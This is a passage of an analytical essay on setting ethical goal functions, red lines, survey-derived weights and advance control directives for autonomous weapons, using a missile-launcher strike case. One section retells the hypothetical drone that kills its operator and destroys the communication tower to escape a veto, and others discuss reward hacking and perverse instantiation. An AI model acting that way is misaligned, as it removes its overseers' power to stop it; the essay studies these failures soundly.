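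A weight on civilian deaths therefore has little effect unless someone also fixes the other weights. Suppose the legislature sets *w* at 3 because it wants aircraft to wait in cases like this. If the commander raises the value of the launcher from 10 to 20, striking again scores higher than waiting, by 11.5 to 10. Elands and colleagues require the mission goal function to comply with the ethical one but give no test of compliance. To make its weight binding, the legislature would also have to cap the value that a commander may give to a military goal.

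Engineers also affect the choice, despite the separation of goals from methods. With *w* = 2, the aircraft strikes if it estimates the chance of civilians in the building at below 22.5%, and waits if the estimate is higher. Its estimate is 20%, so a sensor model that gave a slightly higher figure, above 22.5%, would reverse the decision even with the same weights.

### Averages and worst cases

These scores are averages. A legislature might accept a small average loss and still want to rule out a one-in-five chance of killing ten people.

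Elands and colleagues mention another way to combine outcomes, which is to judge each course of action by its worst one. The worst outcome of an immediate strike is that ten civilians die and the launcher survives, for a score of −5 − 10*w*. If the aircraft waits, the worst outcome is that the launcher escapes, for a score of −5. Breaking off always scores −5. Striking now loses for any positive *w*, however small, and waiting ties with breaking off. (The five deaths in the town are themselves an average, so a stricter calculation would need the largest number who might die there.)

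The tie is a poor result for the town, because waiting gives a 60% chance of destroying the launcher and breaking off gives none. The aircraft could use the average to break ties, but the worst-case rule would still ignore how unlikely the worst outcome is. It would forbid the strike even if the chance that anyone was in the building were one in a million.

There are options between the two. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, allow a function to apply a curve to a quantity instead of a constant rate. If the penalty grew with the square of the number killed by the strike, ten deaths would subtract 100 points with *w* = 1. The expected penalty would be 20, and an immediate strike would score −11.5. Somebody would have to defend to the public why the tenth death counts for more than the first.

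The choice between these rules can decide the launcher case whatever the weights. Yet Elands and colleagues present the rules as available algorithms and don't say whether the legislature, the commander or the manufacturer should choose one. Their principle that value judgements belong to the legislature implies that an engineer should not make this choice.

### Adding a red line

Elands and colleagues suggest combining the goal function with a few hard-coded rules, such as the rules of engagement, which they call a "red line". Suppose one rule forbids a strike when the chance that civilians are present exceeds 10%. The aircraft's estimate is 20%, so it discards the immediate strike before comparing scores. It then waits, whatever the weight *w*, because 4 is better than −5.

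Arkin's governor could also have blocked this strike, but it left the next step to the planning software. Here the system still ranks the remaining options, so a veto doesn't leave it without a plan. The veto lowers the score of the chosen option whenever the forbidden action would have ranked first, by 2.5 points in this case if *w* is 1. Elands and colleagues accept that red lines may produce less useful solutions, and expect people to trust and understand the system more readily in return.

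The red line's effect depends on the weight. With *w* = 3, the function would refuse to strike above a 15% chance of civilians even without the rule, so the rule changes the decision only between 10% and 15%. With *w* = 1, the function alone would allow strikes up to 45%, so the rule changes the decision between 10% and 45%. At 9%, the aircraft strikes with either weight. An enemy who knew the rule could protect a launcher by parking it beside buildings that are probably occupied.

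### Lives, launchers and the law on one scale

Some critics will reject the goal function, arguing that a human life and a destroyed launcher have no common unit. Elands and colleagues reply that conflicts between rules occur anyway, and that only a trade-off can resolve them. An officer who orders the strike has also ranked the launcher against the people who may be in the building. In the formula, the order implies a *w* of at most 2.25, though the officer never stated a number.

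That reply is right about the single decision, but it doesn't establish a general scale. People can choose between two options without having a fixed rate for trading off all others. An officer might accept a risk to ten people in an office, refuse an equal risk to ten people in a school, and have no answer for a third case. A function returns an answer in every case, including those where the people who set its weights would have none.

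Aliman and Kester discuss a more technical objection by Peter Eckersley, who warned in 2018 against giving AI systems utility functions that score only outcomes. His warning rests on theorems from population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people. The theorems show that no ranking of such futures can satisfy certain plausible conditions together. They apply only loosely to the launcher case, which is about people already alive.

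Eckersley's own solution, which is more useful here, is to build uncertainty into the function, for example by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. Aliman and Kester accept this provided that the system then asks a person, because they don't want a machine to settle a serious moral question by chance. A legislature that could not agree on a value of *w* might therefore enact a range from 1.5 to 3. Striking scores higher at one end of the range and waiting at the other, so the aircraft would have to ask. The legislature would still have to choose a default for when the link is down and the aircraft cannot ask.

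A weighted sum can also violate the legal principle of distinction, even though it resembles a proportionality assessment. Distinction forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the gain, but a formula with any finite *w* would allow such an attack if the gain scored highly enough. The TNO researchers can avoid this by keeping absolute prohibitions out of the sum. Aliman and Kester treat legal rules as constraints on the function, which would remove unlawful actions before the system compares the rest.

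This answer works well for distinction and less well for rules that require judgement. The law gives no figure for "excessive" harm, so the legislature would have to choose *w* without one, and a court might later disagree with the result. With *w* = 1 an immediate strike scores highest, but the duty to take precautions may require the aircraft to wait, so a good score does not prove that a strike is legal. Someone would have to turn each of these duties into a constraint, and would face the same problems as the people who write rules for Arkin's governor.

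### The drone that attacked its operator

A system may also satisfy its formula literally without achieving the intended outcome, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call *specification gaming* in a post from the AI company DeepMind. For example, a student who copies someone else's homework earns the reward for good work without learning anything.

The best-known military example is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing and operations, told at a conference in May 2023 (Air Force Times, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). In the story, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone killed the operator for withholding permission. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication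 tower that the operator used to stop it.

None of this happened, in reality or in a simulation. The first published summary of Hamilton's talk described a simulation, but he later said he had misspoken and the Air Force had never run the experiment. An Air Force spokesperson called it a "hypothetical thought experiment". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) adds that, according to the Air Force, the thought experiment came from outside the US military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story illustrates how penalizing one harmful act can leave another unpenalized, but it is not evidence of how any drone behaves.

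*U* has gaps of this kind. Suppose the launcher moves from the building to the town's water pumping station. If a strike there would kill nobody directly, it scores as harmless in the formula, even though the town would lose its water. The designers could add a term for water, but they would then have to consider electricity, hospitals and roads too.

Some of TNO's safeguards would work better than others against the imagined drone. The ban on the drone changing its own goals would achieve nothing, because its goal stays the same throughout. The commander's veto would fail as soon as the drone destroyed the tower. A red line against attacking friendly forces and their equipment would stop both attacks, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

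A short list of permitted actions would be safer still. If the aircraft can only strike the launcher, wait or break off, it cannot attack a tower. But it also cannot invent a better option, as a pilot might by flying low over the building so that anyone inside leaves before the strike. Aliman and Kester acknowledge this limit in *Moral programming* and quote the physicist David Deutsch, who regards creating new options as the most important part of decision-making and thinks that choosing from a fixed list leaves it out.

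*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that problems such as reward hacking and harmful side effects are new forms of one of utilitarianism's oldest difficulties: how to create agents that pursue their own ends without undermining the rights or interests of others. It also points out that a system trained by rewards may learn from a misleading correlation, because it has no access to the goal behind the reward. A planner that consults an explicit goal function avoids that error, but it can still go wrong if its designers left something out of the function.

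### Why the function must be as varied as the situations

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, call such failures "perverse instantiation". In one of their examples, a machine told to make all people happy kills everyone, because then nobody is unhappy. They attribute this partly to a badly chosen goal and partly to scoring only the final state of the world. A better measure of happiness would not be enough, because a machine could still kill the people who score badly on it. The goal function also has to take into account that people today are appalled by how the machine achieves the result.

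In their paper on requisite variety, they support this with two ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. A heater with only an on switch can warm a cold room but cannot cool a hot one. Roger Conant and Ashby later argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

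Aliman and Kester apply these ideas to moral judgement in four steps:

1. A goal function should keep a machine's behaviour within what people find morally acceptable, so it has to model their judgements.
2. Those judgements depend on who acts, what they do, whom they harm, who is judging, and when.
3. If two cases differ in a way that matters to people and the function cannot register the difference, it will misjudge at least one of them.
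4. Nobody can make human morality simpler for the machine's convenience, so the function has to contain more of the relevant distinctions.

Aliman and Kester present this as a security problem. An attacker who understands people's moral intuitions can look for cases that the function gets wrong and arrange for the machine to meet them. In the launcher case, *U* has no term for the pumping station, so an enemy who wanted the town to lose its water could park the launcher there and let the aircraft do the damage. Aliman and Kester concede that even a sufficiently varied function would not prevent a separate kind of attack, which deceives the sensors.

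In their notation, classical utilitarianism uses *U*(*s′*), which depends only on the resulting state *s′*. They propose *Uₓ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the value an observer *x* gives to the whole change from state *s* to state *s′* through action *a*. The launcher formula already does this in part. If only results counted, a death in the building would weigh the same as a death in the town, and *w* would have to be 1. Setting *w* at 3 expresses the view that it is worse to kill a bystander than to fail to save someone from the enemy.

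Aliman and Kester find support for the wider formula in the psychological theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see it as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. That helps to explain why people might want *w* greater than 1, but it doesn't show that they are right to. A model of public opinion also reproduces public prejudice. For example, voters may care less about foreign civilians than about their own soldiers, while the law protects civilians regardless of nationality. The legislature would have to correct such preferences before encoding them.

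Ashby's law explains why a simple goal function will fail in some situations, but not which distinctions the function should include. Trying to include every morally relevant feature brings back part of the problem that led Werkhoven and colleagues to goal functions, because listing them all is nearly as hopeless as writing a procedure for every situation. A weighted sum handles new combinations of familiar features better than a rulebook does, but it cannot account for a feature it lacks. Each added term also makes public scrutiny more difficult, because a published function becomes harder for a citizen or a member of parliament to follow.

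### Revising the values

Aliman and Kester accept that people can only approximate an ethical goal function, because nobody can ask the public about every possible future. They therefore want society to revise it regularly, much as democracies hold regular elections, through what they call a socio-technological feedback loop. Before deployment, researchers would present simulated events to people as films, audio stories or virtual reality and record how pleasant or unpleasant people found them. After deployment, researchers would compare the results with a measure chosen in advance, such as public satisfaction with the system.

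The weak point is that people may respond too slowly. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester cite an example by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which an automated factory has the goal of producing as many bottles as possible. By the time its owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. A bad weight in a military goal function could likewise affect many missions before the next revision. The same problem arises within a mission if the commander needs longer to understand the system's explanation than the situation allows.

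How pleasant people find a simulated strike is also a doubtful measure of whether it is right, because they may be horrified by a justified attack or untroubled by a wrongful one that looks clean on a screen.

### What TNO changed in 2023

In 2019, Elands and colleagues acknowledged that the advantages they claimed for the goal function still needed scientific validation. Four years later, TNO made a broader and more cautious proposal in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), written for REAIM 2023, an international summit on responsible military AI hosted by the Dutch government. The method now centres on the feedback loop, and a mathematical goal function is only one of the tools it may use.

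The new proposal calls such a tool a "harm model" and fits it to the risk. A set of rules may be enough for a fairly predictable weapon in a limited setting, such as the Goalkeeper naval gun. More complex situations may call for better cooperation between people and machines. The mathematical version is for complex, urgent and dangerous situations in which a person cannot realistically make each decision, such as an attack by more missiles or drones than a crew can handle. Even then, the people in charge have to weigh the risk of an incomplete model against the harm that not using the system might cause.

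The loop now has four levels, and decisions at each level constrain the next. Governance covers laws and principles, design covers how people will control the system, configuration covers its limits for a particular use, and operation is the mission itself. Problems at one level can lead people to revisit decisions at the levels above. A new mission may therefore require changes to the configuration or even the design, whereas under the 2019 proposal the commander would mainly write a new mission goal function.

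In an invented example that illustrates the method, small drones carrying grenades attack a United Nations compound while refugees are walking towards it. The commander shoots down only the drones that are not above the refugees, until she loses the video picture that shows where the refugees are. She could keep firing and risk hitting them, or cease fire and expose the compound, where the first refugees will soon arrive. Instead, she switches the defence system to automatic. It still receives the data and is designed not to attack drones above people, though it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

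The insurgents then assemble rocket artillery in the nearby village, a danger that may lie outside the system's model. Elands and colleagues conclude that the designers must extend the model if they can, and that the human operator must take over when it doesn't cover the situation. This is a sensible response to the limits of any goal function, but it works only if somebody notices the gap and a person is available. The launcher aircraft has lost its link and may be unable to recognise that a pumping station matters. The self-assessing machines that Werkhoven and colleagues wanted in 2018 would have to detect what is missing from their own model of the world. The 2023 paper describes the whole method as "heavily under research", and its example is an untested story.

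The paper still holds the legislator responsible for making the values explicit, but a team now defines the goals and values for each system and use. Its members might include lawyers, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers, AI developers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to decide. Such a team knows more about a particular weapon than a parliament does and can set aside a formula that doesn't suit that weapon, but it has a weaker claim to speak for society. Elands and colleagues expect the government to choose the members, and admit that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team represents everyone with a stake in the decision. The people who might be inside the building perhaps have the largest stake, and they would depend on other people on the team to speak for them.

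## Deriving the values from people: choice experiments and triage research

A team that sets the weights for a military system can base them on a discrete choice experiment, in which researchers describe two or more options, ask people which they prefer, and work out the weights from their choices. Asking the public directly how many destroyed launchers a civilian life is worth would work less well, because few people could answer and many would object to the question.

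### How choices become weights

Suppose 100 people consider a launcher that an aircraft could destroy without hurting anyone, and 88 choose to destroy it. The researchers then change one detail, so that destroying the launcher would kill one civilian, and only 27 still choose to destroy it. The usual way to turn such figures into weights is the logit model, which links the value *V* of each option to the chance that a person picks it:

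*P*(A) = *e*^*V*(A) / (*e*^*V*(A) + *e*^*V*(B))

If two options have equal value, people choose each 50% of the time. If one is worth 1 more than the other, people choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, about 88%. Leaving the launcher alone has a value of 0, so the first answer gives destroying it a value of 2. In the second question, destroying it has a value of −1, so the civilian's death subtracts 3. One death therefore counts 1.5 times as much as one launcher.

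Real experiments vary several attributes at once, and a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The method doesn't require people to explain their values, which they often struggle to do. But the choices are hypothetical, and tired or confused participants may rely on a shortcut that the model then treats as a moral preference.

### Trade-offs that people refuse

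Every set of weights implies an exchange rate. In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) asked 99 Dutch car commuters whether they would support each of 16 transport schemes. Each scheme raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries nationwide by 100 a year, and road deaths by five a year. In the standard model, five extra deaths weigh about as much as €240 a year in tax for each car owner.

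Many people find a comparison like this offensive in itself. The psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock call it a taboo trade-off because it sets something people hold sacred, such as life or friendship, against something ordinary, such as money. Chorus and colleagues give the example of a government that would spend €2 million on flood defences to save a life, and would also torture a suspect to save one. It would then seem consistent to torture a suspect to prevent €2 million of property damage, but most people would reject that conclusion. Weighing one life against another is painful but not taboo, and giving up money to save lives isn't taboo either.

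To measure the aversion, Chorus and colleagues added to their model a penalty for any scheme that cut tax or travel time while increasing deaths or injuries. The fitted penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.69 for five deaths and 1.05 for €300 of tax. By these figures, and leaving aside people's general preference for keeping things as they are, the average respondent would pay about €200 a year to prevent five deaths but would want a tax cut of about €320 to accept five more. The evidence for the penalty is modest, because it is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but narrowly not in a two-sided one. A more flexible version of the model fitted the data better, and in that version the penalty varied widely between people.

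The commuters had to support or oppose each scheme, so the experiment could measure reluctance but not refusal. The evidence of refusal comes from earlier work that Chorus and colleagues review. In one study, a relatively high share of participants refused to name a fair price for a pen that its seller had received as thanks for helping a fellow student. In another, just reading about taboo trade-offs provoked moral outrage and made people more inclined to volunteer for a good cause. According to Fiske and Tetlock, people refuse such trade-offs because making the comparison already violates the value, as when a friend damages a friendship by naming any price for a visit.

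Forced choices don't show when a respondent would refuse the trade altogether. Even if one person in ten would never accept a civilian death for a military gain, the fitted weight is still finite, so the minority's view is lost unless someone writes it as a separate prohibition.

The wording of the question also affects people's answers. In a study by Tetlock, support for saving 200 lives instead of 400 to free public money ranged from 35% to 72%, depending on how the researchers presented the decision. In the launcher case, a questionnaire could set two civilian deaths against destroying a launcher, which sounds like a taboo trade-off, or against the lives of people in the town, which sounds like a tragic one. Both descriptions are accurate, but they could produce different weights.

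Even a well-measured penalty might not belong in a machine. Chorus and colleagues suggest that citizens may feel the aversion only when they make the choice themselves, not when a government imposes the policy. If so, part of the penalty reflects the discomfort of choosing, which a machine doesn't feel. A legislature would then have to decide how much of the penalty expresses a moral judgement.

### What Dutch students wanted from an automated car

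Gros and colleagues at Utrecht, Eindhoven and TNO used this method to build an ethical goal function for automated vehicles. They recruited 89 people on a university campus in the Netherlands and removed two after attention checks. Of the participants, 78% were students and 80% were between 18 and 24. Each person answered 24 questions about an unavoidable dilemma, choosing one of two actions for the car or no action, which gave 2,088 choices.

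Six attributes described each outcome: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. The researchers call the age attribute "fair innings", after the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a full life.

The function works in two steps. If one option involves at most a minor injury and the other involves a severe injury or death, the car chooses the milder one, regardless of everything else. If both options fall in the same group, the car compares weighted totals, with separate weights for severe and mild cases. These are the weights for severe cases, where a lower number makes an outcome less acceptable:

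| Attribute | Weights in severe cases |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury +0.45, death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99, severe trauma −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | full 0, partial −1.40, none −1.89, victim of outside factors −1.47 |
| Victim's age | over 80: 0, 50–70: −0.33, 20–49: −1.77, child: −1.30 |
| Legality of the car's action | legal 0, minor offence −1.71, moderate −1.24, severe −1.87 |
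| Environmental harm | minimal 0, low +0.49, moderate −0.41, high −0.60 |

If two outcomes differ only in that one victim ran into the road without looking and the other was on a crossing, the gap of 1.89 implies that about 87% of participants would have the car hit the one who ran out.

Some of the weights are hard to believe. The model weights a minor traffic offence more heavily than a moderate one, and harm to an adult under 50 more heavily than harm to a child. The weight for a minor traffic offence (1.71) is also larger than the difference between the weights for a severe injury and a death (1.15), although every participant said that physical harm should always count and 21% said that legality never should. The age weights have large margins of error, and 13 pairs of estimates in this version of the model were very strongly correlated, so the method could not reliably separate their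 effects.

Gros and colleagues then dropped or merged some of the weights. The simpler model predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to differences in values. That is plausible, but some participants also said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

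The most important part of the function, the rule that puts physical harm first, comes from a pilot study and from what participants said about their reasoning, not from the fitted weights. No question in the main experiment set a severe outcome against a mild one, because the researchers expected physical harm to outweigh everything else. The rule is sensible, but the experiment didn't test whether people would still follow it if, for instance, the severe injury were very unlikely.

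Gros and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and want to repeat it in other countries. They also plan to show people the car's decisions in simulations, along with the reasons for them, and ask whether the decisions are acceptable.

### From road traffic to war

Researchers could use the same procedure for war by describing strikes instead of swerving vehicles, fitting weights and publishing the level of agreement. The two-step structure could also apply, since it resembles a goal function with a red line. The finding that people weigh attributes differently when lives are at stake could apply too, which suggests that a legislature may need more than one set of weights.

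The weights themselves could not carry over from cars to military aircraft. An automated car never has a reason to hurt anyone, but a military aircraft may have orders to kill, and the first question is whether the people it endangers are lawful targets. The car study also weighed legality against five other attributes, whereas the laws of war have to be followed regardless of other considerations.

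The age and responsibility weights would be especially hard to reconcile with the law. If the building in the launcher case turned out to be a home for people over 80, the age weight would make a strike more acceptable, though the law gives those residents the same protection as other civilians. A civilian who carelessly walks into a combat zone doesn't lose protection either. Gros and colleagues note that participants used age in their choices even though they called it ethically problematic, and that Germany prohibits its use in automated driving.

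The car function could not settle the launcher case anyway. Striking may kill people in the building and waiting may lead to deaths in the town, so both options are severe. None of the six attributes measures how many people die or how likely their deaths are, so a military questionnaire would need to add both.

Surveys about traffic and war also differ in who bears the risk. A student answering questions about traffic might be the driver, the passenger or the pedestrian. Even so, according to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, people's preferences for their own car are likely to be more self-serving than the rules they recommend for cars in general. In a survey about war, the civilians near the target would not be among the respondents, so nothing in the survey would correct the respondents' bias towards their own side.

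### Software that decides like a trusted medic

The American defence research agency DARPA takes its values from experts instead. When DARPA (2022) announced its In the Moment programme, it pointed out that two experienced commanders facing the same situation may make different choices. The programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. It concentrates on difficult decisions, which according to Army Technology its manager, Matt Turek, defines as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree. Such decisions have no agreed right answer, so the researchers test whether software can decide as a particular expert would, and whether people are then more willing to delegate decisions to it.

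Hu, Ray and colleagues published 62 triage scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). The scenarios cover six attributes, which they drew from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. The attributes include fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. Without adjustment, the software prioritises the thief because of his injuries, but with moral desert set high it prioritises the other patient.

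Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the contractor's version. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the software then uses a simple calculation to select the option whose rating is closest to the expert's own score. If a medic scores 0.8 for moral desert, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and the other patient first at 0.9, the software chooses the other patient. Kitware (2025) reported that, in its own tests, this method raised the average match with the target scores by 31% over unadjusted software.

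The programme's evaluation team tested the effect on military medical staff. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results for 64 participants from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured how much each participant tended to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour members of their own unit, protect their own safety, and look for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Each participant then rated decision-makers whose choices matched theirs to different degrees.

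Participants trusted the closer matches more, but the effect was small. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When choosing which program to delegate to, participants preferred the matched software to the unadjusted version in 85% of choices, but they had to pick one of the two, so the result doesn't show whether they would hand a patient over to either. Kitware also gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, which started in April 2025, added cyber security and aims at delegation without a person supervising each decision.

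British researchers ran a related trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, describes the design but gives no results. Participants worked through mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop and in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this prevents general opinions about AI from affecting the answers, but it also means the trial tests trust in a like-minded colleague, and medics who know they are dealing with a machine may be less willing to delegate.

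Neither trial could show that the matched decisions were better for patients. People may trust software that decides as they would, whether their decisions reflect good judgement or prejudice.

### Measuring how hard a task is

DARPA's ASIMOV programme focuses on testing and aims to measure how ethically difficult a task is for an autonomous system. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded benchmark that shows how such a measurement can work. The paper doesn't mention ASIMOV, and its results should not be taken as the programme's own. The benchmark starts from five principles for military AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and breaks them down into 135 things that a simulator can observe, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

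Each observation has a difficulty score from 0 to 100, set by the easiest of its conditions, which include rain, fog, altitude and time of day. A test with heavy fog but almost no rain therefore counts as easy, because passing it shouldn't certify a drone for bad weather in general. The benchmark also reports "confidence", the share of observations the drone passed.

Users have to read the difficulty score and confidence together, because failing an easy task can raise the difficulty score. In the paper's example, a drone passes tasks rated 30, 50 and 80 on its first run and scores 30, the lowest of the three. On its second run it fails the easiest task and scores 50, because the calculation leaves out failed tasks. Its average score rises to 40, and only the drop in confidence from 100% to 83% shows the failure.

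Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searches for objects such as mobile radars, using 215 configurations. The drone recognised vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test of mission success alone. But it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier configurations, and the researchers conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely.

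The term "ethical difficulty" doesn't fit everything the scale measures. In the vehicle-detection example, a high score means that the vehicle is hard to see. The launcher beside the building would be easy to see at noon in clear weather, but the decision would still be hard because people might be inside. Other parts of the benchmark vary how many civilians are nearby and how close they are, but someone has to decide how much each factor adds to the difficulty. Users can change the tables that set these amounts, so a commander and a humanitarian organisation could give the same test different scores.

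### Whose values should count

Where the law gives a definite answer, no survey result or expert profile should override it. States have already accepted the law, and it protects people who have no say in the attacking country, including wounded enemies and foreign civilians. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, for example, medical staff may treat one wounded soldier before another only for urgent medical reasons. Software that matched a medic's preference for his own unit could break this rule, and the medic might trust it more because of the match. But the law doesn't rank every lawful option, so choosing among them requires values from another source.

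The public should have a say in these values because armed forces act in its name. Elands and colleagues describe the ethical goals as part of a "social contract". But survey respondents can disagree, and the system's behaviour can then depend on how their answers are combined. In the goal function from the previous section, the aircraft waits if *w*, the weight on each civilian killed by its strike, is above 2.25. Suppose 60% of respondents want *w* to be 1 and 40% want it to be 5. The average is 2.6, so the aircraft would wait, but a majority vote would make it strike, and we can't tell from the survey data which method is fair.

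A legislature can make that choice openly. It can hear arguments, exclude factors such as age, and defend the result to voters, who can remove its members. This is a better basis for authority than a sample of students, or even a perfectly representative survey. But legislators answer to the same biased voters, and few have any experience judging what a military target is worth.

Experienced officers know how quickly a launcher can move and what harm it might do if it survives, and lawyers commonly judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. An officer who must answer for a machine's actions also has good reason to want the machine to share their judgement. But experience doesn't settle the cases that In the Moment studies, because the programme picks ones on which experts disagree. If each medic's software copies that medic, two patients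 with the same injuries may receive different treatment because the software uses different medics' profiles.

*Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some researchers on automated driving favour combining the public's moral intuitions with expert judgement. For military systems, dividing the work makes more sense than combining judgements, because the groups are good at different things. The law should remove forbidden options before any weighing starts. The legislature should set the weights for harm to civilians, using surveys as evidence of what the public would accept and how deeply people disagree. Officers should estimate the facts and assign the target a value, capped so that it can't cancel out the legislature's weights.

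In the launcher case, the officer would supply the value of destroying the launcher and the 60% chance of success after waiting, while the legislature would supply *w*. If the legislature could agree only on a range for *w*, the officer's judgement might still decide between striking and waiting. The officer would have to record that judgement before take-off because the aircraft will lose its link.

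## Authorising actions in advance: Devitt's control directives

An officer who makes such a judgement before take-off needs a way to record it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, a document agreed before deployment that authorises what a system may do in stated future circumstances. Kate Devitt, of the Australian research organisation Trusted Autonomous Systems, modelled it on the advance care directive, which patients can sign to record which medical treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

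Devitt argues that if armed forces can justify using an autonomous weapon in a given case, they should set out the justification in a directive that others can check. She doesn't argue for any particular weapon. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and software that counters cyber attacks. She uses Australia as a case study, but notes that the country has not committed to the idea.

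### Too fast, too slow or too many at once

Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argued in 2012 that people who decide to use lethal force must have enough time to deliberate. Devitt describes three situations in which they don't. A missile defence system may fire before anyone understands what is happening. An uncrewed submarine may cross the deep ocean so slowly and uneventfully that the person watching it stops paying attention. A swarm may make more decisions at once than anyone can follow.

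Training helps a little, because soldiers can practise some ethical responses until they become quick, but they cannot speed up careful reasoning about an unfamiliar problem in the same way. Human supervision also has limits. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part legal study, warns that operators tire on long watches and struggle to keep pace with machines. They may be unable to intervene effectively, especially if the display does not show how uncertain the system is.

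Devitt proposes deliberating earlier, in a simulation that runs at a human pace. Planners would slow the missile defence down so a person could work through each decision, and speed the submarine's voyage up so its rare events came close together. Swarms are harder to simulate because ten aircraft with three options each can combine them in 59,049 ways. Planners would have to run many simulations, study the spread of results and set limits for the whole group.

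Devitt also points out that people can feel responsible for things that happen long after they acted, as a gardener does at harvest time. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks responsibility requires being present. But a commander who has lost contact with a machine can't check on it the way a gardener can check the plants every morning.

The launcher aircraft needs a directive because its radio link fails, not because of its speed. Devitt's proposal covers any period in which people cannot reach the machine.

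### What the document contains

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each state. A directive describes the machine, including its range, sensors and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather in which people can rely on it. It lists the missions it authorises, the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It also makes the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour they authorised. The rest covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records that investigators will need afterwards.

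Planners also have to consider what the machine will not do. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens. It could help, but that might reveal its position. If nobody thought about this beforehand, the vessel will sail on. Devitt holds commanders responsible for such omissions as well as for actions.

A directive is likely to be much longer than an order to a person, because it has to spell out the machine's options and the conditions for each. During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the authorised action and keeps a record, which it passes to the commander when contact resumes.

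### Who writes it and who signs it

The drafting team consists of the commander, legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists, and specialists in the technology and the operation. They work through scenarios and agree what should trigger each action. The commander signs the result before the operation. Devitt considers whether the whole team should share responsibility, but prefers to assign it to specific people, because other countries must be able to judge whether a use of force was appropriate and proportionate.

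A signature means little if the person signing doesn't understand the document. In medicine, a care directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with doctors over a long period rather than in a single conversation, and misleading information can undermine it. Devitt argues that a commander who is told only the facts that favour deployment has likewise not made a free decision. She also warns against box-ticking, which is a risk with the on-screen acceptance in Arkin's responsibility advisor. Under her proposal, commanders would spend many hours in simulation before signing.

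People who authorise a machine's actions in advance would need to know how it reasons, when it halts and what its reports mean. Suppose a ground vehicle reports with 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. In good light, with objects like those in its training data, a commander could reasonably believe the report. But an enemy could produce the same reading with cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

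Just Security sets a lower standard for commanders, who need to understand a weapon's risks but can leave the programming to experts, just as they don't have to study the physics of bullets. That seems right for an officer who uses a weapon within limits set by others, but an officer who writes the limits needs to understand more, because choosing a 10% threshold requires some idea of how the machine arrives at 10%.

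Devitt expects senior officers to need only a summary of the key decision points, but suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. She says the state would ratify directives but doesn't describe how. *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph by Deveraux (2026), addresses similar issues through four "pillars" for using these weapons: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Some lawyers have used Devitt's term. For example, a chapter by Mishra, Singh and colleagues in *Meaningful Human Control and Morality* adopts both the directive and the medical precedent.

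### A directive for the launcher

For the launcher case, the operative part of a directive might read:

1. Destroy the missile launcher that threatens the town. Attack nothing else.
2. Stay inside the marked search area. This permission ends at 10:00 today.
3. Strike only if the radar and the camera both identify the launcher.
4. Do not strike if the chance of hitting any civilian is above 10%.
5. If line 4 rules out a strike, follow the launcher and strike when line 4 allows it.
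6. If the link fails, keep to every other line and keep trying to reconnect. Return at 10:00, or earlier if fuel runs low.
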